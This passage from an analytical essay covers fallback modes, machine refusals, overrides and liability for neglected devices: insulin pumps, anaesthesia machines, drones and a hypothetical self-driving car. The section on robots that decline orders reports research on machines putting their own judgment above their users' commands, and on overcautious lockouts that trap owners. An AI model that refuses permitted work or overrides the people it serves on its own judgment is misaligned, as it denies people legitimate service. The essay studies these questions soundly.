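If the calibration expires, the pump sounds an alert and, as Medtronic's *Safe Basal* describes, ignores the sensor and delivers insulin at a constant rate based on the user's past doses. It does the same if it receives no readings for more than five minutes, if a finger-prick result differs from the sensor's by 35% or more, or if it has been delivering at its maximum rate for four hours. If nobody resolves the problem within 90 minutes, the pump changes to manual mode and follows a background rate programmed in advance.

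So the pump stops adjusting insulin automatically but keeps delivering it. Similarly, a Tesla with a blocked camera may turn off its self-driving features and leave the owner to drive.

The table shows why a constant rate is a sensible fallback. The numbers are illustrative, for a user who needs one unit of background insulin an hour and whose blood glucose falls by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl) for each extra unit.

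| What the pump does for 90 minutes | Insulin delivered | Eventual effect on glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | None, 1.5 units too little | About 75 mg/dl higher |
| Delivers a constant rate that is 20% too high | 1.8 units, 0.3 too much | About 15 mg/dl lower |
| Believes a false high reading and triples the rate | 4.5 units, 3 too much | About 150 mg/dl lower |

Since 150 mg/dl is an ordinary reading for someone with diabetes, the outcome in the last row could be fatal. Stopping is much less dangerous over 90 minutes, but the danger grows every hour. The constant rate has the smallest error, but even that would reach 80 mg/dl over an eight-hour night.

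Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode* explains that when the insulin pump switches from Auto Mode to manual mode, users who want it to pause insulin when their glucose is low have to turn that function on again. The function needs sensor readings, so its absence makes no difference while the sensor isn't working. The danger comes when the sensor works again and the user assumes that the protection has returned too. A fallback should restore such a protection as soon as the readings it depends on come back.

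Returning to automation can also be slow. According to Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard Auto Mode*, some alarms on the later 770G reset the pump, and the user must then turn Auto Mode on again and wait through a five-hour warm-up.

### Why people stopped using automatic mode

In *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, Lal and colleagues followed patients who started on the 670G between May 2017 and May 2018. Of the 84 patients who agreed to take part, 79 provided data. They were 9 to 61 years old. Of the 68 patients with data from the first week, 67 started Auto Mode.

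| Time since starting | Patients known to have stopped using Auto Mode, out of 79 |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 22 (28%) |
| 6 months | 27 (34%) |
| 9 months | 28 (35%) |
| 12 months | 26 (33%) |

Most who gave up did so within three months. Of the 26 who weren't using it after a year, 16 blamed sensor problems. Three had trouble getting supplies, three were afraid of low glucose, two preferred injections and two stopped because of sport. Lal and colleagues name alarms and calibration as major concerns for patients.

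Patients who used Auto Mode more had better long-term glucose levels, but Auto Mode may not be the reason, since patients who calibrate on time probably also take more care over meals. If Auto Mode does help, about a fifth of the patients (16 of 79) gave up a better treatment because of sensor problems, and the calibration meant to protect them from bad readings was probably part of the reason. A designer who counts only the errors that a strict calibration rule prevents will miss this harm.

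A separate study found a lower figure and a similar explanation. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) reports that nearly a fifth of first-time users stopped using the system, mainly because they had difficulty meeting its technical demands.

Medtronic discontinued the 670G in 2021, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*. Manufacturers have since removed much of the maintenance that these systems required. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* lists the sensors that work with six families of systems and marks only Medtronic's older Guardian 3 as requiring calibration.

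Newer systems still need a fallback for missing readings, and the fallbacks differ. After 20 minutes without readings, Insulet's Omnipod 5 delivers the lower of two rates, the one its software has calculated and the one the user has programmed. Tandem's Control-IQ returns to the programmed rate and resumes automatic control when readings return. The iLet, from Beta Bionics, can continue for a limited time on finger-prick results that the user enters. Omnipod's fallback gives more weight to the danger of too much insulin, which can harm a sleeping user before anyone notices.

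Some evidence suggests that patients find the newer designs easier to live with. *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a trial in adolescents and young adults in which Medtronic's 780G, the successor to the 670G, kept glucose in the target range for longer than the 670G and gave fewer alerts, with a similar amount of low glucose. In *Impact on glucometric variables and quality of life*, 28 children and teenagers on the 780G were in automatic mode 99.8% of the time two days after it became their normal setting. That study was small, had no comparison group, and took this measurement when enthusiasm was probably at its highest.

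### Rules for safety after a fault

IEC 60601-1, the main international safety standard for electrical medical equipment, requires a device to stay free of unacceptable risk when any single fault occurs, such as a broken wire or a failed protective circuit. A manufacturer can meet this requirement with one protection that is extremely unlikely to fail, or with two if someone or something will detect the failure of the first before the second fails.

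Neglected maintenance makes it less safe to rely on two protections, as it does with a car's backup brake. Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein, has two independent limits on its flow, and the hospital skips the inspections that would reveal a fault in one of them. If that limit failed, the hospital might not find out until the other failed too, leaving the pump with no working limit.

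The standard also protects *essential performance*, meaning any clinical function whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. This fills a gap in Stolte and colleagues' definition of a safe state, which counts only the risk that the system itself poses. A ventilator that has switched itself off may be electrically harmless, but the loss of its essential performance puts the patient in danger.

A supplement, IEC 60601-1-10, covers devices that measure something in the patient's body and adjust the treatment automatically. It applies to all kinds of control software, including neural networks, according to IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2008), the European edition. It defines a *fallback mode* as the state such a device enters when it detects a fault and stops its automatic operation.

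FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) recommends that manufacturers follow this supplement. In one of its examples, a device is automatically delivering a drug when its sensor disconnects. The device can notify the user and continue delivery at a predetermined level, much like the 670G.

The guidance emphasizes the needs of the person who takes over. The device shouldn't obstruct them, and its designers should consider how quickly someone can react. It should display why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should have the user enter any treatment they gave in the meantime, or it might repeat a dose. The manufacturer should then test whether real users can do all this.

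Automation can leave people badly prepared to take over. The FDA warns that they may trust the device too much, monitor it less and lose their skills. Automation can also hide a patient's decline. For example, a device may keep a patient's blood pressure normal by repeatedly raising the drug dose, so no alarm sounds even as the patient gets sicker. If the device then develops a fault, a nurse has to take over a much harder case than the display suggested.

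The guidance isn't binding, and it was written for new devices going through approval, not for hospital devices overdue for maintenance. But it recommends that manufacturers consider drifting sensor calibration, parts that no longer meet their specifications and interactions between faults, all of which become more likely when maintenance is late.

### Why different devices need different fallbacks

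The FDA notes that a response that is safe for one group of patients or in one setting may not be safe for another group or in another setting. The table lists fallbacks for some common cases.

| Device | What happens to the patient if it stops | Reasonable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator, for someone who can't breathe unaided | Brain damage can begin within minutes | Keep ventilating at fixed settings and sound an alarm, while staff fetch a hand-squeezed bag |
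| AED | The heart is already failing to pump, and few patients survive without a shock | Attempt the shock, and if that fails, tell the rescuer at once to continue chest compressions |
| Infusion pump delivering an opioid painkiller | Pain returns | Stop and sound an alarm, because an overdose can stop the patient's breathing |
| Infusion pump delivering a drug that maintains blood pressure | Blood pressure can collapse within minutes | Continue at the last safe rate and sound an alarm |

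Two infusion pumps of the same model, with the same fault, may need to respond differently depending on the drug each is delivering. A pump's software can select the right response only if it has a record of the drug, so a hospital that lets staff skip that entry can't rely on the pump to respond correctly. A pump that has lost control of its flow must stop whatever the drug, so a patient who depends on a blood-pressure drug needs a second pump nearby.

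Some ventilators adjust the oxygen automatically, using a clip that measures the oxygen in the patient's blood. If the clip falls off a premature baby's foot, the ventilator should hold the oxygen near its recent level rather than default to the lowest setting, ordinary air (21% oxygen), or the highest, pure oxygen. Ordinary air could give the baby too little oxygen, and a long period on pure oxygen can damage a premature baby's eyes.

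An AED differs from the other devices because wrongly refusing to operate takes away almost all of the patient's chance of survival, while a failed attempt loses only a little time. It should still refuse to shock a heart rhythm that a shock can't help, but that decision depends on the patient's condition, not on whether the owner replaced the pads on time.

### What the patient has if the device stops

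A medical device should refuse to operate only if the patient would be better off with whatever remains when it stops. The harm of refusing, in the threshold rule, depends mostly on the alternatives. A hospital can discard a surgical instrument whose use counter has run out because it has another in the cupboard. It can also withdraw an overdue infusion pump if it has ten spares, but a patient on a ventilator at home may have none.

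A medical device can estimate the probability that it has a fault, but it usually can't detect whether a spare is nearby, so someone else has to determine that. Manufacturers can handle this by enforcing maintenance between patients. An overdue infusion pump could warn staff for weeks, then prompt them to choose another pump before starting a new infusion, but it should never stop an infusion in progress because its service date has passed.

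The owner can also arrange a backup before the device fails. A clinic that lends a patient a second ventilator can recall the first for service without putting the patient at risk, and an insulin user with a spare pen can survive a pump failure. A manufacturer recalling a faulty device should send the replacement before the patient returns the original.

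## Designing overrides and access to repair

An override can help when people have no substitute for the machine and have information it lacks. A family escaping a wildfire, for example, may have only one car, while a hospital can keep a spare pump. Some faults should allow no override. The designer has to decide which faults do allow one, who may use it and for how long, what they must confirm, and what the machine records.

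### Overrides that already exist

Pilots have the widest authority. Under the US rule in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot has the final say on operating the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from any of the general flight rules, but only as far as the emergency requires, and must send a written report if the regulator asks. FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) adds that a pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must notify the controllers as soon as possible.

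The rule covers emergencies in flight, so it doesn't let a pilot take off with broken equipment that the airline's list requires to be working. It also changes only what the pilot may legally do, so if an aircraft's software blocks an action, the pilot needs a separate way to override the software.

Anaesthesia machines, which supply gases to patients during surgery and help them breathe, test themselves before use. A patient who needs emergency surgery may not be able to wait for the full test. The *Apollo Operator's Manual*, for a machine made by Dräger, therefore lets staff cancel the test, but warns that some functions may then be limited and tells them to run the full test as soon as practical. In the emergency start described in the manual's *Safety Features* chapter, the clinician turns on the oxygen and ventilates the patient by hand while the software loads. After the clinician cancels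 the full test, the machine still runs a minimal one, which takes about ten seconds.

According to *Safety Features*, staff can cancel the full test ten times in succession, after which the machine accepts no further cancellation until it has completed a full test. This limit is a good way to detect a habit of skipping tests, because even if half of all starts were real emergencies, ten in a row would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 sets of ten. But a train crash could produce a real run of emergencies, and the eleventh patient would then need another source of air. British guidance by Hartle, Anderson and colleagues requires a self-inflating bag to be immediately available wherever staff may give anaesthesia. If one full test resets the count, staff could also get around the limit by skipping ten tests, running one and skipping ten more.

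Under GE's manual for the Carestation 620 anesthesia machine, staff must run the full test at least once every 24 hours, but they can bypass it in a patient emergency. The machine then displays a reminder and logs the bypass. Unlike a fixed limit, a log never delays care in an emergency, but it discourages misuse only if somebody reads it.

American fire trucks and ambulances have an exemption instead of an override, so the crew doesn't have to press anything. EPA's *Heavy-Duty Highway Program* (2012) lets manufacturers program these vehicles so that a problem in the emissions system doesn't reduce their power or speed. Cummins' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2018) gives a clogged soot filter and an empty diesel exhaust fluid tank as examples.

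EPA's *Emergency Vehicle Rule* (2014) lets manufacturers of off-road machines include an override that gives operators short-term relief from emissions controls if a stoppage would put human life at risk. EPA's *Standards of Performance for Stationary Compression Ignition Internal Combustion Engines* (2016) did much the same for stationary engines. It makes sense to treat off-road machines differently from fire trucks, because any trip by a fire truck may be urgent, while a bulldozer mostly does ordinary work and only occasionally clears a road after a flood.

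These emissions rules are a weak precedent for the example car, whose misaligned camera could kill a cyclist on the first trip.

Drone software has the loosest overrides. ArduPilot and PX4 both allow forced arming, which enables the motors even though a pre-flight check has failed. This is useful on a test bench, or when a pilot has good reason to think the check is wrong. ArduPilot also lets owners turn off individual checks in its settings, and those checks stay off until somebody turns them back on. This is riskier than a single forced arming, because the next pilot may not know that anyone changed the settings.

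### Research on machines that decline orders

Robotics researchers have studied when a machine should refuse an order, but they have mostly considered dangers in its surroundings rather than faults in the machine itself.

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five conditions for a robot to accept an order. The robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it and be free to do it now. The person must have the standing to give the order, and the task must not violate any principle. They write the last two conditions as a rule, in which α is the robot and φ is the task:

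obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot takes on the task if it is obliged to do it and has no permission to leave it undone. It has that permission if anyone might be harmed.

In one demonstration, a person orders a small robot to walk forward off an edge. The robot refuses and explains that there is no support ahead. It refuses a second time because walking is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it, and the robot walks.

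The person's promise to catch the robot is a good reason for it to comply, because catching it would prevent the harm. However, the robot accepts the promise without checking that the person can keep it. The owner of a car with a steering wheel can similarly offer to take over the driving. A passenger in the example car can only say that he accepts the risk, which doesn't protect a cyclist.

The condition about physical ability comes closest to self-diagnosis, but the robot's rules treat ability as something it either has or lacks, so they can't account for a camera that detects most cyclists but misses some. Briggs and Scheutz's distinction between supervisors, who can give ordinary orders, and administrators, who can also give reserved ones, applies better to cars. A car could let a passenger request an emergency trip but let only a technician end a calibration lockout.

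Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) argue that the phrasing of a refusal matters too. If a car reports "front camera blocked on the left side" instead of "trip unavailable", its passenger knows what to check.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) models machine refusal on a guide dog that refuses to lead its handler into traffic. In the paper's five steps, the machine keeps a standing goal such as the person's safety, interprets the immediate order, infers the plan behind it, checks whether that plan conflicts with the standing goal or the order, and, if it does, looks for a solution such as an alternative route, a question or a refusal. Mirsky assumes that the machine and the people it works with have the same goals, that the machine's limits are clear and that human designers keep ultimate control.

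By this standard, most refusals over neglected maintenance are not intelligent disobedience. Mirsky's example of a factory arm that stops because of a faulty motor counts only as "perceived disobedience", since the arm follows a fixed routine and doesn't deliberate. The last step is still useful to a designer, because a car that can't safely make a trip can offer a slower route or call a taxi. The assumption of shared aims fits a guide dog and its handler better than a car and its owner, who may accept more risk to pedestrians in order to arrive on time than the pedestrians would.

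In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model the guide dog's problem as a game in which a leader proposes actions and a follower obeys or disobeys. The leader can recognise an action that reaches the goal but can't tell harmful actions from harmless ones that don't reach it. The follower can distinguish all three kinds of action. It earns a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking any other.

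If a safe path to the goal exists, the players reach it when both play optimally. Otherwise they can end up in a *safety trap*, a set of situations in which no available action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another such situation. The follower can then keep collecting points for preventing harm while the leader makes no progress toward the goal.

A badly designed lockout is a safety trap. Suppose the example car refuses to drive until a workshop calibrates its camera, but the nearest workshop is 30 kilometres away and nobody will tow the car or send a technician. Each refusal prevents a dangerous trip, but the owner has no way to end the refusals. The owner is stuck even if the car is right to refuse every time. Hornig and Mirsky assume that the follower, here the car, always identifies harm correctly, and they warn that traps are especially dangerous for real systems,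 which make mistakes.

A machine can also refuse too often because its designers left something out. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that always obeys with one that infers what a person wants from past orders and acts on its own estimate. They define its *autonomy advantage* as:

Δ = E[reward from the robot's own choice − reward from following the order]

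If people sometimes give mistaken orders and the robot's model of them is right, the best possible robot does better than an obedient one, but only by sometimes disobeying. In simulations, a robot whose model omitted some things the person cared about could do worse than an obedient one. Adding irrelevant things to the model reduced performance much less.

The car with the 32% camera alarm has the same problem. By the earlier harm estimates, refusing is better by 27 on a commute (32 − 5) but worse by 48 in the more distant wildfire (32 − 80). A car without information about the fire would refuse both trips, and an override lets the passenger supply that information.

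Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models improve. That advice only partly applies here, because they assume that the person knows what matters, the robot has to learn it, and both want the same result. In the example, the owner knows why he is travelling, but the car has better evidence about its camera, and the cyclist has no say in the order. Carmakers could still use one of their methods, in which the robot obeys for a while and records how often its model would have led it to disobey early orders. Frequent disagreement suggests that the model is wrong. A carmaker could run its refusal software in well-maintained cars without letting it stop them, and investigate if it would often have refused.

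### How overrides go wrong

Overrides easily become routine because most of them end without harm. If an impaired car has one incident every 10,000 miles, as in the earlier example, a ten-mile trip carries a risk of one in 1,000. An owner who overrides the refusal for one such trip every day has about a 69% chance of getting through a year without an incident. He may conclude that the refusals are pointless, especially if some are false alarms.

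The person who presses the button may also not be the one in danger:

| Override | Who uses it | Who bears the risk | What protection remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency authority in flight | The pilot | Everyone aboard, and people below | A trained person at the controls |
| Skipped anaesthesia test | The clinician | The patient | A short self-test and ventilation by hand |
| Relief from emissions controls | The operator | People who breathe the exhaust | The relief is short |
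| Forced arming | The drone's pilot | People near the drone | The pilot's control and the drone's in-flight safety functions |
| Override in the example car | The passenger | The passenger, and people on the street | Only what the manufacturer has built in |

A pilot has a strong reason not to misuse the authority because the pilot is on the aircraft. A clinician is not at risk but has training, a professional duty to the patient and a bag within reach. The passenger in the example car shares some of the danger but can do nothing about it once the car is moving, so the override itself has to limit what the car does.

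eCFR's *In-flight emergency*, a US rule for small drones, gives a remote pilot the same authority to depart from the rules in an emergency as a pilot in the cockpit, although a crash wouldn't hurt the remote pilot. That is reasonable in flight, where departing from a rule may be the only way to avoid hitting someone, but it is a poor argument for forcing a take-off, because a drone on the ground endangers nobody.

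The owner of the example car might want to send it empty to collect his daughter from school. If he is at his office when he overrides the refusal, he can't look at the lens and won't be in the car if it crashes. Refusing an empty trip usually does little harm, since the daughter can take a taxi. The car should therefore accept an override only from somebody who is with it, unless people elsewhere need the car to escape.

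### Why the owner needs access to repair

If a refusal is meant to make the owner get a repair, it is unfair when the owner can't get one. The part may be out of stock, or the manufacturer may withhold the tool that clears the fault. Poor access to repair is a reason to drop any refusal that serves only as pressure, and to make the manufacturer provide the repair or another way to travel. It rarely justifies letting an impaired car drive, because the car is just as dangerous to a cyclist whether or not the owner can get it repaired.

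Farmers have fought over access to repair for years. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the tractor maker Deere, alleging that only its dealers could get the fully functional version of its repair software. Deere rejected the allegations.

In February 2026 EPA told makers of off-road diesel machines that they can't use the Clean Air Act to justify withholding repair tools or software. According to EPA (2026), manufacturers had interpreted the law's ban on tampering as preventing them from sharing essential tools, so farmers had to go to authorised dealers even for repairs they could have made in the field. EPA also says many farmers chose older machines without modern emissions controls because they could fix those themselves, though it gives no figures. The incentive is plausible, and a driver who expects lockouts he can't clear has a similar reason to keep a 20-year-old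 car.

Washington Examiner's *EPA issues guidance backing farmers ‘right-to-repair’ equipment* reports that the guidance also confirms that people may temporarily override emissions controls to make a repair, provided they return the machine to compliance. Deere itself had asked EPA to confirm this in June 2025. The legal effect is small, and the guidance is useful mainly because it removes an excuse for restricting repairs. Farm Policy News' *EPA Affirms Farmers’ Right to Repair Equipment* (2026) notes that it follows existing regulations, and Farm Equipment's *EPA Issues Guidance on Self Repair of Nonroad Engines* (2026) reports that equipment dealers initially read it as changing neither the law nor current practice.

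In July 2026 EPA issued similar guidance for road vehicles. According to EPA's timeline, manufacturers must offer everyone, on reasonable terms, the same service and repair information they give their own branded service centres. EPA's *Freedom to Fix* lists what this covers, including training materials, diagnostic data, reprogramming information and tools for purchase. Manufacturers don't have to share protected software code or other confidential business information.

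None of this would help the owner of the example car much, because the Clean Air Act covers emissions, and a misaligned camera doesn't affect them. He would need a separate rule that covers sensors and driving computers, and an exception for confidential software could still exclude the program that calibrates the camera.

Testing the repair is better than restricting who may do it. Manufacturers have a serious argument for limiting access, because a careless workshop could set the camera at the wrong angle and endanger strangers, but a manufacturer's own workshop can make the same mistake. The manufacturer could sell the calibration targets and software to any competent workshop, and have the car end the lockout once the camera passes the measurement and test drive described earlier. The software could store the measurements so an inspector can later check whether a workshop has been cheating.

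The workshop also needs its own override, like the one the EPA permits for emissions repairs. A service mode could let a technician move the car at walking pace inside a closed yard and switch itself off when the car leaves.

### An override rule for the example car

The hardest part of the rule is how far to trust a passenger who claims an emergency. The earlier harm estimates give an answer if the override only ever produces a restricted trip. With a 32% alarm, a slow escape from the more distant wildfire has an expected harm of 39.6, compared with 80 for staying, so a true claim saves 40.4 units. If the claim is false and the trip is a commute, driving slowly has a harm of 7.4, compared with 5 for refusing, which costs 2.4. The override does more good than harm if the share of true claims is above:

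2.4 / (2.4 + 40.4) ≈ 6%

The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| Alarm | True claims needed if the car then drives normally | True claims needed if it drives slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 36% | 6% |
| 92% | Never worthwhile | 39% |

In the earlier example where 1% of owners on ordinary trips lie, about 9% of emergency claims are true. That is enough to justify a slow trip with a 32% alarm, but not anything else in the table. Limiting the speed also discourages lying, because a commuter gains little from a car that can't use the motorway.

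The example car's owner has ignored its notices, so the figure for its alarm is probably closer to 92%, and the computer errors add a danger that the figures leave out. His word alone should therefore not be enough to override the refusal, but an official evacuation order for his address or confirmation from an emergency dispatcher should be. A disaster can also cut off the phone network, as San Francisco's power cut partly did. If the car can't reach anyone, it could accept a passenger's word once, but not again until it has been repaired. Some owners would cheat by blocking the signal, but they would get only one slow trip before needing a repair.

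| Choice | Rule for the example car |
|---|---|
| Who may use it | Somebody in or beside the car, including a borrower. A remote operator may send an empty car only to help people escape |
| Faults it covers | A dirty or misaligned camera and intermittent computer errors, if the car can still detect obstacles ahead and stop for them |
| Faults it never covers | Failed brakes or steering, no working way to stop safely, or a computer that can't keep control of the car |
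| Evidence | An evacuation order or a dispatcher's confirmation. If the network is down, the passenger's word, once per repair |
| Confirmation | The car shows the blocked picture, names the fault and asks the passenger to wipe the lens and confirm the destination |
| Limits | One trip to a hospital, shelter or other safe place, at a speed that lets the car stop within the distance it can reliably detect |
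| Record | The fault, the evidence, the route and the time. The owner gets a message at once, and the manufacturer's safety staff review every use |
| Afterwards | The lockout returns when the car arrives. A technician repairs the car there or has it towed |

Passengers cannot override a restriction by changing a permanent setting. If the manufacturer's reviewers find that most overrides relied on false claims, they can ask for better evidence. If most were justified, the refusal threshold is probably too low. Records of overrides will also matter if the car hits someone on an overridden trip and a court has to decide who is liable.

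The rule doesn't let the owner override a refusal for an ordinary trip, even one that matters a great deal to him, such as a job interview. The risk to a cyclist is the same as on any commute. The manufacturer can offer him a taxi and a home visit from a technician.

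## Assigning responsibility when maintenance was missed

Suppose the example car doesn't refuse. It drives its owner to work, misjudges a cyclist's position and injures her, and her losses come to $1 million. The owner had ignored two notices about the camera. The manufacturer's software had detected the problem and let the car drive anyway. The table shows how four sets of rules would treat the cyclist's claim.

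| Rules | Whom the cyclist can claim from | What the ignored notices change |
|---|---|---|
| California | The manufacturer, the owner or both | A court can put part of the fault on the owner |
| Britain | The car's insurer | Nothing for her |
| Germany | The owner and his insurer, without proving fault | They help her prove negligence, which removes a cap on damages |
| EU product liability | The manufacturer, if the car is defective | Nothing for her, but an injured owner could receive less |

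### The clause California deleted

In April 2017 General Motors wrote to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars. The company worried that manufacturers might be held responsible for every problem regardless of "the acts of intervening parties", as Insurance Journal (2017) reported. In October the DMV adopted much of the company's wording in its draft rules. Under the draft, a manufacturer would be responsible for the safe operation of a self-driving car if the car had been maintained to the manufacturer's specifications.

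California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2017) explains that manufacturers should not be responsible when poor maintenance may affect a car's ability to drive lawfully. This is a fair concern, because a manufacturer can't wipe the lenses on a car kept at its owner's home, and an owner who never pays for a crash has one less reason to wipe them.

But the clause was much broader than its purpose required. It counted only modifications that affected the self-driving technology, but it did not limit maintenance in the same way. The Center for Auto Safety (2017), a consumer group, asked whether a missed oil change would excuse the manufacturer, and the wording might have allowed that. Consumer Watchdog's *DMV Overreached* (2017) describes a hypothetical crash that the software plainly caused while there was mud on a sensor. The manufacturer could deny liability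 because nobody had wiped the mud off, even if the mud did not contribute to the crash.

California's trial lawyers saw a moral hazard in the clause, because the manufacturer writes the maintenance specifications and could make them impossible to meet. Tesla already tells owners to make sure the cameras are clean before each drive. For an owner who makes two trips a day, that means 730 checks a year, and hardly anyone will do them all. The clause could also have left the cyclist to claim from an owner with too little insurance, even though she had no influence over his maintenance.

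The DMV deleted the clause within two months. Associated Press' *California regulators nix rules limiting carmaker liability* (2017) quotes Consumer Watchdog's John Simpson calling this a "major victory for consumers", but the victory was more limited than that. The DMV deleted the clause because, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text*, existing law already had well-established principles for apportioning liability. For the same reason, it also deleted a requirement that companies testing driverless cars accept liability for crashes their technology caused, which left both questions to the courts.

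California courts compare the fault of everyone involved. If a jury put 60% of the fault on the manufacturer and 40% on the owner, their shares of the $1 million would be $600,000 and $400,000. The cyclist could still collect her medical bills and lost earnings in full from either. Under the deleted clause, the manufacturer could have argued that its share was zero.

### California's compulsory refusal for missed updates

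The October draft also made owners responsible for running the latest software. The Center for Auto Safety objected that manufacturers control the updates, and that many owners, including some of the elderly and disabled people the cars are supposed to help, couldn't be expected to manage them. The DMV dropped the requirement for owners and instead required manufacturers to tell them about updates.

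California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, finalised in April 2026, goes further by prohibiting a manufacturer from letting a privately owned car drive itself on public roads until the car has the updates the manufacturer has released for safety, maps and changes in traffic law. A car that has missed an update must therefore refuse to drive itself, and the manufacturer, which can block the car, must enforce that refusal.

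This is a sensible place to put the duty, but the rule has no grace period or exception for emergencies, so a missing map update could keep a family from escaping a wildfire. A blocked camera is usually far more dangerous than a slightly old map, yet the rules contain no similar ban on driving with an overdue calibration.

California addresses physical maintenance by requiring manufacturers to inform owners. The manufacturer must give each owner an agreement to accept before the car first drives itself. The manual must explain how the car behaves with a damaged sensor, how to fix the problem, and what the owner and manufacturer are each responsible for. The manufacturer must also plan how to educate people who buy the car second-hand. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the rules define "end user" to distinguish owners' responsibilities from manufacturers'. The manufacturer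 still writes most of the list of owners' responsibilities.

An accepted agreement is decent evidence that the owner knew what he had to do, but not that his daughter knew, since she may never have seen it.

Manufacturers must also show that they can pay damages. These rules may change, because the Teamsters union has promised to challenge them in court and some state and federal politicians have promised to undo them, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

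### Britain's insurers pay first

Under Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer compensates the victim when an insured car causes a crash while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove whether a camera, the software or the owner was at fault. Hogan Lovells' *The road ahead* describes this as fairly onerous for insurers, who pay the whole claim and may then face a long legal battle to recover the money from the manufacturer. They have two years from the settlement to begin that action, according to Keoghs' *Driverless Vehicles and Product Liability*.

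Section 4 of the act makes an exception for neglected software. If an insured person is hurt in a crash that results directly from his failure to install a safety-critical update, the act lets his policy limit or exclude the insurer's payment to him. This applies only if he knew, or reasonably should have known, that the update was safety-critical, meaning that the car would be unsafe to use without it. The insurer must still pay anyone else hurt in the crash, but it can recover that money from him as far as the policy allows.

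This exception is much better than the one California deleted because it applies only if the neglect caused the crash and the owner had a fair chance to know about it. It doesn't cover dirty lenses or overdue calibrations.

Another section frees the insurer from paying the person in charge if the crash was *wholly* due to his negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that wasn't appropriate. An insurer might try this argument against the owner of the example car, but it would struggle to prove that his negligence was the only cause, since the car's software had approved the trip.

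The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this insurance scheme and applies it to cars the government has authorised as self-driving. It also makes a company answerable for how each authorised car drives. A person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for insuring it and keeping it roadworthy. A licensed operator must oversee any trips a car makes with nobody ready to take over. The owner of the example car would therefore have professional help, though how much of the maintenance falls to the operator depends on the detailed regulations. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

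### German inspections and the new EU directive

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires the registered keeper of a driverless vehicle to maintain the systems it needs to drive itself. Under a 2022 ordinance, the keeper must have the vehicle checked each day before it starts work, including its brakes, steering, lights, tyres and sensors. The keeper must also arrange a full inspection every 90 days, following the manufacturer's manual.

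A bus company with a depot can carry out up to 365 checks and four full inspections a year on each vehicle, but doing so would remove much of the convenience of owning a car for a private owner. The law seems to have been written with fleets in mind, since it also requires an approved operating area and a qualified person to supervise the vehicle remotely.

The cyclist wouldn't need to prove that the keeper had missed an inspection, because German keepers are liable for injuries their vehicles cause even without fault. That liability is capped at €10 million per crash for personal injury caused by automated driving, twice the usual amount. If she proves negligence, the cap doesn't apply.

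The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A carmaker can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when it sold the car. The directive removes this defence if the car is unsafe because it lacks an update that was within the carmaker's control. The carmaker keeps the defence if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it, because the installation was outside its control.

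The directive treats an injured owner differently from an injured stranger. If the owner is hurt and his own negligence contributed, a court may reduce or refuse his compensation. But his negligence doesn't reduce the compensation the manufacturer owes the cyclist. The manufacturer would owe her the full $1 million and could then try to recover part of it from the owner under national law.

A claimant would first have to show that the car was defective. A dirty lens is not a defect in itself, but courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and any manufacturer can foresee that some owners won't clean their cameras. A car that sets off after detecting that its camera is blocked may therefore be defective, even if it left the factory in perfect working order.

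### What private buyers can own today

These rules have applied to few private cars so far. It is unclear whether Tensor has delivered a car to any private customer, or what its contract requires of owners. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022. The system drives on some motorways, but a driver has to stay ready to take over, so the car is not driverless. Tesla car owners have to supervise their car's system whenever it is driving.

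*Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless Vehicles* (Wyatt, 2019) cites statements from Volvo, Mercedes-Benz and Google promising to accept responsibility. A buyer should ask whether a late service voids such a promise and, if so, whether it does so only when the lateness caused the crash.

### How liability changes the refusal threshold

In the earlier estimates, a commute with a blocked camera does 100 units of expected harm and refusing does 5, so the car should refuse if the probability of a blocked camera, *p*, is above 5%. A manufacturer that considers only its own costs will use different numbers. Let *s* be the share of the crash harm that it pays for. Let *k* be the share of the harm of refusing that it bears, through refunds, taxis and lost customers. Letting the car drive then costs the manufacturer 100*ps*, and refusing costs it 5*k*. It will refuse when:

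*p* > 0.05 × *k* / *s*

The shares in the table are illustrative.

| Who pays | *s* | *k* | Manufacturer's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer pays for every crash | 100% | 10% | 0.5% |
| The manufacturer and the owner split the cost | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| The owner pays for nearly everything if he neglected the car | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| The owner pays for everything if he neglected the car | 0% | 10% | The car never refuses |
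| The manufacturer pays for every crash and every refusal | 100% | 100% | 5% |

If the manufacturer always pays for crashes but seldom for refusals, its cars will refuse to drive too often. If neglect shifts the cost of crashes to the owner, neglected cars, which are the most likely to be impaired, will refuse too rarely. The threshold for refusing is right whenever the manufacturer pays the same share of crash costs and refusal costs, even if that share is small.

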